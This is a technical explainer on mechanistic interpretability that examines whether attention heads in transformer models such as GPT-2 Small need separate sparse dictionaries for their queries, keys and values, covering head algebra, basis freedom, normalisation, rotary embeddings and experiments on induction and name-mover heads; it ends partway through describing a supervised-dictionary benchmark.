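# Separate sparse dictionaries for the queries, keys and values of attention heads

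## Attention heads, sparse dictionaries and the question of separate features

An attention head is the component of a transformer language model that carries information from one token to another. For each token, the head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, extracts information from each of them, and adds the weighted sum to the current token's vector. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, learned from data, that is used to describe the model's internal vectors. It expresses each vector as a sum of only a few directions. In good cases, a person can tell what a direction represents, such as that the current sentence is a question.

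Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations a trained network performs, first trained these dictionaries on the vector that all components of a model share and on the activations of its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that alternate with attention. An attention head reads the shared vector three times, to compute a query, a key and a value. Some researchers have since looked for a separate set of features for each, though it is not obvious in advance that separate sets exist.

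### How one head works

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the algebra of a head in a way that keeps its two jobs apart. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies residual vectors by three learned matrices to form a query at the current position and a key and a value at every position it can attend to:

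$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

In GPT-2 Small each of these vectors has 64 dimensions, so each reading discards most of the 768. The 64-dimensional space is the head space. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the attention score of position $j$ as seen from position $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}$$

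The table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because a model of this kind cannot attend to tokens that come later. Finally the head mixes the values in these proportions, and a fourth matrix converts the mixture back to 768 dimensions for addition to the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into these formulas makes the three small vectors disappear and leaves two matrices:

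$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K)\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The first, the QK form $W_Q^T W_K$, takes a pair of residual vectors and returns a score. The second, the OV map $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes at the query position for each token it attends to. Both are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 Small, with rank at most 64. Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by $\sqrt{64}$, the bias terms and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual vector before each layer reads it), all of which GPT-2 Small has. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) writes the QK form as $W_Q W_K^T$ because its weight matrices are transposed relative to the ones here.

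The QK and OV matrices do separable work. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the non-linearity was in the choice of where to attend. They also found that the separation has an unwanted side effect in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". Once the attention weight on "keep" is set, the head moves the same information whether "in" or "at" is attending, so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

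Still, the key and the value both come from the same vector, $x_j$. Separate matrices allow a head to use different features for scoring a token and for copying from it, but do not require it to.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and relying on only a few being present at once. If that is right, it may be possible to recover the directions by searching for a set of vectors that outnumber the dimensions, where every activation can be rebuilt from only a few of the vectors.

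A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small two-layer network. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes how active each latent, or learned unit, is on an input $x$, and a decoder rebuilds the input from those activities:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_m f_m(x)\, d_m$$

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $d_m$ is the direction that belongs to latent $m$, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a charge for activity:

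$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high value gives few active latents and a poor reconstruction, a low value gives the reverse, and with no sparsity penalty the network could copy its input without disentangling anything. Later variants, such as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, replace the ReLU with other activation functions.

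Bricken and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer, with 8 billion data points and between 512 and 131,072 latents for 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the same procedure for the residual stream, the MLP or the attention sublayer, and Bricken and colleagues remark in a footnote that one could decompose the keys and queries of attention heads too. A latent is evidence, sometimes weak, for a feature of the model, and Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

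A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it predicts a different activation from the one it takes as input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained wide, sparse networks to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, because an SAE on the output gives no general account of how the layer computed it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses MLP transcoders to trace circuits, with 163,840 latents per layer. For an attention head, the natural version takes the residual stream as input and predicts queries or keys. Each latent then has an encoder direction in the residual stream and a decoder direction in head space, whereas each latent of an SAE trained on the keys has both in head space.

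Two numbers recur in evaluations of all these dictionaries. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$1 - \frac{CE(\text{reconstruction}) - CE(\text{intact})}{CE(\text{zeros}) - CE(\text{intact})}$$

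where $CE$ is the model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and "zeros" means that a vector of zeros replaces the activation. If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, zeros raise it to 5.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.4, the dictionary recovers 80%. For GPT-2 Small, with one SAE per layer on the heads' mixed values, Kissane and colleagues report an L0 between 3 and 21 and loss recovered between 76% and 99%.

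The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on its denominator, which is the increase in loss from zeroing the site. Zeroing a whole layer may increase the loss greatly, while zeroing the keys of one head only makes all its scores equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly. If that barely increases the loss, the denominator is small and the percentage is not very informative. Loss recovered is therefore a poor basis for ranking dictionaries from different sites.

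### Two test cases: induction and indirect object identification

Researchers understand a few attention circuits well enough to know roughly what a good dictionary should find in them. The simplest is induction, which continues a repeated sequence. If token A is followed by B and later occurs again, the model raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction favours "sat".

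Two heads in different layers produce the effect. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the residual stream at B also records that A came before. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current A and its key from that record. The two match, so the head attends to B, and its OV map copies B to the output. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in two-layer models without MLPs. In a later correction, they added that two of the induction heads in their example also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the key-side information can be less simple than the standard account suggests. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language can't help. Larger models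 also have such heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova) reports that disabling a small number of them in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B cuts performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%.

The other standard case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because its scoring or prompts were different. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads.

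The circuit ends with the name-mover heads, chiefly 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). From the last position, they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name. To test the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name's position through the OV map and on to the output vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

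Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer the name movers away from "John". Wang and colleagues found them by path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's contribution to the name movers' queries with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. When they did this for the S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads' contribution contains two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the greater effect.

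This is some evidence that a head's query and value carry different information, since the query holds mainly a place to avoid and the value holds a name to copy. But Wang and colleagues studied whole heads, so their result doesn't show how many features a query contains or in which directions they lie. They also didn't test the name movers' keys, arguing that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much about the task. The circuit is also redundant. When they disabled all the name movers, other heads took over and the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. A dictionary that badly distorts a name mover's queries could therefore look harmless if judged only by the model's final answer.

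### The question in three parts

The claim that attention needs dictionaries of its own contains three claims that can be true or false independently:

1. The features that affect a head's score through the query differ from those that affect it through the key.
2. Both differ from the latents of an SAE trained on the residual stream.
3. Both differ from the features that decide what the head moves.

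Whether queries and keys have separate features can depend on where they are compared. In induction, the query-side feature is "the current token is A" and the key-side feature is "the previous token was A". These are different facts about a position, and the model can represent both at once, so they should have different directions in the residual stream. In head space, however, the resulting query and key must point in roughly the same direction to produce a high attention score.

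Scoring and moving look clearly different in induction heads, which score a token by its predecessor and copy the token itself. The difference is less clear in name mover heads, which both attend to names and copy them, so a single latent for "Mary" could plausibly serve both the key and the value.

The comparison with residual-stream SAEs matters most in practice, because researchers already have those dictionaries. Every later head and MLP uses the same residual stream, as does the final prediction, but the SAE's training loss doesn't account for any of them. Bricken and colleagues say explicitly that their training ignores the downstream effects of the directions it finds. Squared error weights mistakes of the same size equally in every direction, whereas a head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ amplify some directions and nearly erase others. A direction along which the residual stream varies little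 can therefore dominate one head's scores even when using one of the SAE's limited number of latents to represent it would barely reduce the training loss.

The SAE may still capture what the head uses. The head might select from the SAE's latents, in which case the general dictionary is good enough and we only need to find which latents matter. It might respond to sums of many latents, so that a single query-side feature appears in the SAE as dozens of small contributions. Or it might depend on something that the SAE left in its reconstruction error. Only the last two would justify the extra work of training separate dictionaries. GPT-2 Small would need 432 of them, one for each of the queries, keys and values of every head, and they would have no common vocabulary for following a feature from one head to the next.

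## What the head's algebra settles before any dictionary is trained

Queries, keys and values are fixed linear functions of the residual stream, apart from corrections for normalisation and position. This determines much of how their features can relate to the latents of a residual-stream SAE. It also means that some comparisons between dictionaries have no fixed answer.

### The same code with different directions

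Suppose an SAE expresses the residual vector at position $j$ as a sparse sum with an error $e_j$:

$$x_j = b_d + \sum_m f_m d_m + e_j$$

Multiplying both sides by $W_K$ gives the key:

$$k_j = W_K b_d + \sum_m f_m\, W_K d_m + W_K e_j$$

The activities $f_m$ are the same in both equations, so a sparse code for the residual stream is also a sparse code for the key, with $W_K d_m$ in place of $d_m$. The same is true for queries and values. This gives a dictionary for keys without training one on them. Only the directions change. $W_K$ can shorten a direction, map two directions to the same one, or map a direction to zero.

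In GPT-2 Small, the null space of $W_K$ (the set of vectors it sends to zero) has at least $768 - 64 = 704$ dimensions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the query and key matrices of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B all have full rank, so the number is exactly 704 for GPT-2 Small's queries and keys. The matrices' condition numbers (the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any direction it does not erase) were below 1000 and usually much lower. Even a condition number of 100 means that the matrix stretches some of the 64 surviving directions far more than others.

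Few latents will lie exactly in the null space. A randomly oriented unit vector has on average 64/768 of its squared length in the 64 dimensions that $W_K$ uses, so its projection onto them is about 29% of its full length. A feature unrelated to a head will therefore usually change the head's keys slightly. The erased dimensions also differ from head to head. The twelve heads of a layer have $12 \times 64 = 768$ key dimensions between them, so together they can use the entire residual stream.

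Two latents with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ merge in the keys when $W_K d_1 = c\, W_K d_2$ for some positive $c$. The key then depends on their activations $f_1$ and $f_2$ only through $c f_1 + f_2$, so no SAE trained on keys can separate them. A transcoder from the residual stream to keys could still have a latent for each, since its input distinguishes them, but keeping them separate would not improve its predictions of the keys.

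### An example with four features

Take a head with a four-dimensional residual stream, a two-dimensional head space, and one feature along each residual coordinate. Let

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = (2, 1)$$

and let four tokens each carry one feature at strength one. Without the division by the square root of the head dimension, the head computes:

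| Feature on the token | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.40 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.40 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.15 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 1) |

Features 1 and 2 point in the same direction in the key but in opposite directions in the value, so the head must weight them equally and their values cancel. Feature 3 receives some attention but adds nothing to the mixed value. Feature 4 has no effect on the key and receives 5% of the attention only because softmax weights are never zero, yet it supplies the head's entire mixed value, (0, 0.05).

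A dictionary trained on these keys would need two latents. One trained on the values would need three, because SAE activations cannot be negative and so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) need separate latents. A residual-stream SAE would have four. The three dictionaries differ in size and content, but the four residual features still explain every key and value without error. Two different projections of the same features will normally produce different latents, so a difference between key latents and value latents does not show that the residual-stream SAE missed anything.

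The example also shows that tokens with the same key can have different values. A token with features 1 and 2 together has the key (2, 0) and the value (0, 0), while a token with feature 1 at strength two has the same key but the value (2, 0). A key dictionary has to describe these tokens identically, although the head copies nothing from the first and something from the second.

Whether a feature counts as key-side depends on the queries as well as on $W_K$. The score is $q \cdot k_j = (W_K^T q) \cdot x_j$, and here $W_K^T q = (2, 2, 1, 0)$, so for any one query the score depends only on the component of $x_j$ along a single direction of the residual stream. If all the head's queries had the form $(a, 0)$, feature 3 would never change a score, even though $W_K$ preserves its full length.

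### What the scores and the pattern leave open

The numbers in a query or key are partly arbitrary. Take any invertible matrix $M$ of the size of the head space, multiply every query by $M$ and every key by the inverse of its transpose, $M^{-T}$. The scores stay the same:

$$(Mq)^T (M^{-T} k) = q^T M^T M^{-T} k = q^T k$$

With $M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, the query (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), the key (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), and the key (0, 1) does not change. The scores are still $3 - 1 = 2$ and 1. But the angle between the two keys has grown from 90° to 135°, and the cosine between the query and the key of feature 1 has fallen from 0.89 to 0.45. A high score guarantees that a query and a key form an acute angle, but the size of that angle depends on the choice of $M$, so nothing more exact can be inferred from it.

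*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts $D^2$ free parameters for a head space of $D$ dimensions. In GPT-2 Small that is 4,096 per head, or one in 24 of the query and key weights. Values have a similar freedom, because $W_V$ can change by any invertible matrix if $W_O$ changes by its inverse. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that, barring exceptional weights, only these changes of basis and the reordering of heads preserve the function of an attention layer without biases. The theorem covers changes that preserve the function on all possible inputs, so other changes may still make no difference on the inputs that actually occur.

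Training settles on one of many equivalent sets of weights for reasons that have little to do with what the head computes. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) notes that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours some of these sets over others. Morrow trained a small character-level model on Shakespeare and found that the choice of optimiser also matters. Plain gradient descent kept the balance between query and key weights roughly where it began, whereas AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, changed it considerably. Resetting the weights to a balanced version every 200 steps did not worsen the loss.

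The change of basis can alter which features a dictionary represents if it is trained to minimise squared error on keys. An exact sparse code keeps the same activities, because $M^{-T} k = \sum_m f_m M^{-T} W_K d_m$, but an approximate one may not. Suppose $M$ multiplies the first coordinate of the queries by 10, which divides the first coordinate of the keys by 10. In the four-feature example, the keys of features 1 and 2 become (0.1, 0), and a dictionary that left them out would have a squared error of 0.01 on each of those tokens, compared with 1 for leaving out feature 3. A dictionary with room for only one latent would therefore represent feature 3 and omit the direction that receives 80% of the attention.

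Other measurements on queries and keys have the same weakness. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied each head's query weights by a number and divided its key weights by the same number, then ranked the heads by gradient size, as some pruning methods do. In one ELECTRA text classifier, two versions with identical predictions gave rankings that differed in four of the 22 heads to remove, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Kim chose these scalings to expose the problem. In eight public models, the scale factors needed to balance the paired weights were only between 0.837 and 1.077, so large imbalances in overall scale may be rare, though individual directions within a head could still be uneven.

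The QK form, the null spaces of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and whether two features merge exactly are the same for every choice of $M$. Lengths and angles in head space can change with $M$, so a cosine of 0.9 between two key latents describes only one version of the weights. Cosines between key latents and value latents are even less meaningful, because the bases of the two spaces can change independently and their coordinates have no common meaning. A comparison across queries, keys and values has to use something they share, such as directions in the residual stream or the tokens on which the latents are active.

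The softmax also allows a constant vector to be added to the keys, but not to the queries, without changing the attention weights. Adding the same vector $u$ to every key changes all the scores of a given query by $q \cdot u$, and the softmax cancels any amount common to all scores. If $u = (1, 1)$ in the example, the scores become 5, 5, 4 and 3 and the weights stay the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states formally that each head has one such free constant per query position. Adding $u$ to the queries instead would change the score of position $j$ by $u \cdot k_j$, which varies from token to token.

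A single feature can therefore have very different effects through the keys, query and values. Suppose a latent for "this text is in French" is equally active at every position. Through the keys, it adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the attention pattern. Through the query, it can change which tokens the head attends to. Through the values, it reaches the output at full strength, because the attention weights sum to one. In practice, the cancellation through the keys is only approximate, because the model has no evidence of the language at the opening tokens. A key-side feature thus affects the pattern through differences between tokens in the context, which is why Franco and colleagues judge a signal by how much it raises one token's score relative to the others.

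### Why variation in low scores hardly matters

Suppose a head attends over two tokens whose scores, after division by $\sqrt{64}$, are 8 and 0. The second token's weight is $1/(1 + e^8)$, about 0.0003. Raising its score from 0 to 2 increases its weight to only about 0.0025, while raising it from 7 to 9 would increase its weight from about 0.27 to 0.73.

In general, a small change $\delta$ in one token's score changes that token's weight $A$ by about $A(1 - A)\,\delta$. The factor $A(1 - A)$ is 0.25 when $A$ is one half and about 0.0003 for the rival with a score of 0. Squared error on scores or keys treats the two cases alike. In most patterns a few tokens receive nearly all the weight, so a dictionary that reproduces every key equally well will use many of its latents on differences that never appear in the pattern. Training on the pattern avoids this but leaves $M$ undetermined, so it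 may need auxiliary losses to determine the rotation.

This argument has two limits. First, low scores that are negligible individually can matter together. If 1,000 other tokens score 0, a token that scores 8 loses 25% of the attention to them. If they all rise to 2, it loses 71%. In a long text, a shift common to all the unattended tokens can therefore matter as much as a change in the attended one. Second, every later position compares its own query with the same key, and a component of the key that has no effect on one query's attention pattern may determine another's. Variation in a key is irrelevant only if it doesn't affect the pattern of any query compared with that key.

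### Layer normalisation, biases and rotary positions

The formulas so far leave out three things that real models have. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. With biases left aside, and with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $x$ standing for the adjusted versions, the score is then

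$$q_i \cdot k_j = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

The query's $\sigma_i$ divides every score in the row, so it makes the pattern sharper or flatter without changing how the tokens rank. The key's $\sigma_j$ affects only token $j$'s score, so it can change the ranking.

Since $\sigma_j$ depends on everything present at a position, features that $W_K$ erases can still influence the key. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) analyse this interference in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, using a simpler normalisation that divides by the vector's length. If a token has only the relevant feature, at strength 3, its normalised strength is 1. If the token also has an unrelated feature at strength 4, at right angles to the first, the length becomes 5 and the relevant feature's normalised strength falls to 0.6. Menary et al. prove that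 features escape the interference only if each group of them has a constant length and the groups are mutually orthogonal. When they perturbed the lengths by up to about 10% in transformers trained on addition, sparse attention jumped to a different token in about 1% of cases. This suggests that the effect is modest in ordinary use, though the models were small and the task narrow.

A simple remedy is to train the dictionaries on the residual stream after normalisation. The activities then include the factor $1/\sigma_j$, and the projection is exactly linear again. The interference returns only when a researcher deletes a feature before the normalisation, because this rescales all the other features.

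With biases, the head computes $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$, and the score has four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K$$

Neither term with $b_K$ depends on $j$, so the softmax cancels both. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove on this basis that the key bias is redundant. The query bias is not redundant, because its term $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ gives each token a score that is independent of the query position, such as a standing preference for names or for the first token. If the query (2, 1) in the example were entirely bias, every position in the text would share the same set of scores. A key-side feature can therefore affect a head's attention without a matching query-side feature, and an account based only on feature pairs will omit this effect. An SAE's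 offset $b_d$ likewise adds a constant preference through the query and cancels through the key. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, include the biases by giving every residual vector an extra coordinate that is always one.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) change the QK form more seriously. GPT-2 Small adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so position is one more thing that a residual-stream dictionary can represent. Many later models, including Pythia and Gemma-2, instead rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. They divide the head space into two-dimensional planes, and each plane turns at its own rate. When a rotated query meets a rotated key, only the difference in position remains:

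$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for distance $j-i$, so a head has a separate QK form for each distance. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) gives the contribution of a single plane as $\lVert q \rVert \lVert k \rVert \cos(\alpha - \Delta\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between query and key before rotation, $\Delta$ is the distance and $\theta$ is the plane's rotation rate. Two tokens with identical keys can receive different scores at different distances, and *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that the resulting preference need not favour either recent or early tokens.

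In the four-feature example, if the rotation at some distance is a quarter turn clockwise, the key (1, 0) becomes (0, −1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). Features 1 and 2 then score −1 and feature 3 scores 2, so the order reverses even though the features haven't changed. Features 1 and 2 are still merged, because the rotation comes after $W_K$ and cannot restore what $W_K$ removed.

RoPE also restricts the choice of basis. $M$ must now commute with all the rotations, which leaves one rotation and one scaling in each plane, or $D$ free parameters instead of $D^2$. The matrix used earlier no longer qualifies, because at a quarter turn it would change the score of feature 1 from −1 to −4. Angles within a plane therefore mean more in these models than in GPT-2 Small, although the relative scale of the planes is still arbitrary. RoPE doesn't restrict the basis for values.

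The result about key biases does not carry over either. If a model adds $b_K$ before the rotation, the term becomes $x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j-i}\, b_K$, which depends on the distance and so does not cancel. For the same reason, a feature present at every position can affect the pattern through the keys by raising the scores of some distances relative to others. Context-wide features therefore drop out of the key side exactly in GPT-2 Small's architecture, but not in most recent ones.

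*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* summarises a construction by Franco and colleagues that keeps a single QK form. It first applies the shift from the biases and the rotation to the residual vectors, then uses the same $W_Q^T W_K$ at every distance. The construction relies on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ having full rank, and it lets a researcher compute each head's singular vectors only once. It moves the dependence on position into the features, so each feature has a different direction at every position.

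Newer models often let several heads share keys. In Llama-2-70B, Morrow notes, 64 query heads share eight sets of keys. Features that merge in one set of keys merge for all eight heads that share it, and a key dictionary for such a model has to work with the queries of eight different heads.

### What only data can decide

From the matrices alone, we would expect a head's key and value dictionaries to contain different directions, and the key dictionary to need fewer latents than a residual-stream SAE. Whether either dictionary contains a feature that the SAE lacks depends on the SAE's error term, which the matrices don't determine.

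The weights also don't show which features occur. $W_K$ may strongly amplify a direction that never appears in the residual stream at that layer, or that appears only on tokens whose scores are too low to matter. Large entries in a product of weights and latent directions are candidates for features the head uses, but confirming them requires running the model on text.

Correlations between features can mislead. Suppose that features 3 and 4 of the example always appear on the same tokens. The key dictionary has a latent for feature 3, and the value dictionary has a latent for feature 4. Because these latents are active in exactly the same places, comparing their activity would suggest that the head scores and moves the same feature, although the weights use two orthogonal directions. A residual-stream SAE would probably merge the pair as well, since one latent along their sum is sparser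 than two. Whether the pair counts as one feature or two depends on whether they appear separately in other text.

Whether training can recover a sparse code from head space is the hardest question to settle in advance. Random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions have cosines of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream and 0.125 in its 64-dimensional head space. If 16 latents are active at strength one, an inactive latent will pick up a false reading of about $\sqrt{16} \times 0.036 = 0.14$ in the residual stream and $\sqrt{16} \times 0.125 = 0.5$ in head space, so a code that is easy to read in the residual stream may be very hard to read after projection. Trained dictionaries can do better than random directions, so these figures are only a rough guide. If $W_K$ shrinks 13 of the 16 latents to almost nothing, the false reading in head space falls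 to about 0.22, and the key may be easier to decompose than the vector it came from. Only experiments can show how many features survive the projection at a useful strength on an ordinary token, and the answer may differ from head to head.

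## Dictionaries trained to reconstruct the queries, keys or values of heads

The most direct way to look for features in head space is to run a model on a large amount of text, record one head's queries or keys, and train an SAE on them. The loss is the usual squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Queries and keys get separate dictionaries, each trained without regard to the other or to the attention scores that queries and keys produce together.

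### Heads with a known job

Farrell, in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, trained dictionaries of this kind on previous-token, induction and name-mover heads during a two-week research sprint. The models were GPT-2 Small and attn-only-2l, a two-layer transformer without MLPs, and most runs used 200 to 400 million activations. Farrell's undated write-up gives full figures for five dictionaries:

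| Head | Trained on | Latents ever active | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head L0H3, two-layer model | Queries | 250 of 256 | 5.2 | 97% |
| Previous-token head L0H3, two-layer model | Keys | 256 of 256 | 4.3 | 92% |
| Induction head L1H6, two-layer model | Queries | 1,050 of 8,192 | 110 | 99.2% |
| Induction head L1H6, two-layer model | Keys | 215 of 8,192 | 92 | 88% |
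| Induction head L5H1, GPT-2 Small | Queries | 800 of 8,192 | 91 | 97.6% |

In the previous-token head, nearly every query and key latent represented one position in the text. From 500,000 tokens, Farrell took the 2,000 that activated each latent most strongly, and for most latents all 2,000 were at the same position. Each position's query latent had a large dot product with the key latent for the position before it, such as 40 with 39, so the two dictionaries showed the head's attention pattern. Both sets of latents also aligned with the model's position embeddings. Both dictionaries therefore contain position features, and the head's matrices pair each position with the previous one.

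About ten latents responded to tokens instead. One key latent was active on word beginnings that a vowel usually follows, such as "qu", "scr" and "gr". The query latent that matched it best was active on endings such as "ist", "er" and "ian". These query and key latents do respond to different tokens, but Farrell points out that in such a small model, computing the head's score for every pair of tokens would probably also find the pair.

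The results for the induction head matched the theory of induction. Query latents usually meant "I am X" and key latents "I follow X", where X was one common token or a group of related ones, such as "city", "island", "state" and "county". Only 215 key latents were ever active, far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary. Even so, the head could continue repeated sequences of random tokens when its queries and keys were replaced by their reconstructions. Farrell's explanation is that most latents cover several tokens and that a combination of them is specific enough for this.

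In Farrell's main example, a single latent accounted for most of the model's prediction, although an L0 of about 100 suggests a code too dense to interpret. The text begins with "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and ends with "Mr D", and the correct continuation is "urs", the second token of the name. The intact model gave "urs" a probability of 0.89, and with reconstructed queries and keys it gave 0.88. The probability fell to 0.008 when Farrell removed the key latent for "I follow D", and it was 0.78 when that was the only latent kept.

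Farrell then repeated the test on random tokens, with "D" at the same place in both halves of the sequence. Subtracting the latent damaged the prediction after "D" much more than the predictions after other tokens, so its effect is specific to that token. But when Farrell deleted all the other latents at the position after the first "D", he had to make the remaining one five times stronger to restore a high probability. The other latents evidently matter more in some contexts than the Dursley example suggests.

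### Weaker results in GPT-2 Small

The latents were less sharp in a larger model, GPT-2 Small, where each latent for the previous-token head L4H11 covered 10 to 20 positions. Farrell tried dictionaries of 128 to 16,384 latents and up to 500 million activations without getting sharper latents, and could not tell whether they exist. The reconstructed attention pattern was still close to the original.

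Often, about 85% of the latents in GPT-2 Small's heads were dead (never active), and avoiding this raised L0 to around 500. Even the induction head's L0 of 91 is high for a 64-dimensional space. Any positive combination of latents in 64 dimensions can be rebuilt exactly from at most 64 of them, so a code that uses 91 is not sparse in any strong sense. Farrell suspected that longer training would remove many of the weakly active latents.

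The same induction head shows that loss recovered may miss large changes in attention. Its query dictionary recovered 97.6% of the loss, but with reconstructed queries and keys, the head's attention weight on "urs" fell from 0.63 in the intact model to 0.13. GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and the others can make up for the damage to this one.

The name mover 9.9 was even harder to interpret. Using 256 latents, Farrell found one main key latent on "Mary", which was active on first names generally. Five or six query latents were active at the last position, and the strongest responded to text in which first names had already appeared. That query latent and the main key latent had the largest dot product of any active pair, but they also did when Farrell compared the query with either "John". The pair therefore explains why the head attends to names, but not why it attends more to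 "Mary" than to "John". Farrell's calculation also ignored how strongly each latent was active, so it could have missed a difference in strength between the names.

### A benchmark with known features

These dictionaries are hard to judge, partly because nobody knows which features they should contain. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) dealt with this by restricting the comparison to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. It studied the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, where "output" means the attention-weighted sum of values before $W_O$.

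They described each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object ("Mary"), the subject ("John"), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged an activation over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall mean. The resulting vectors form a supervised dictionary, which approximates any activation $a$ as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{object}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{subject}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{Mary first}}$$

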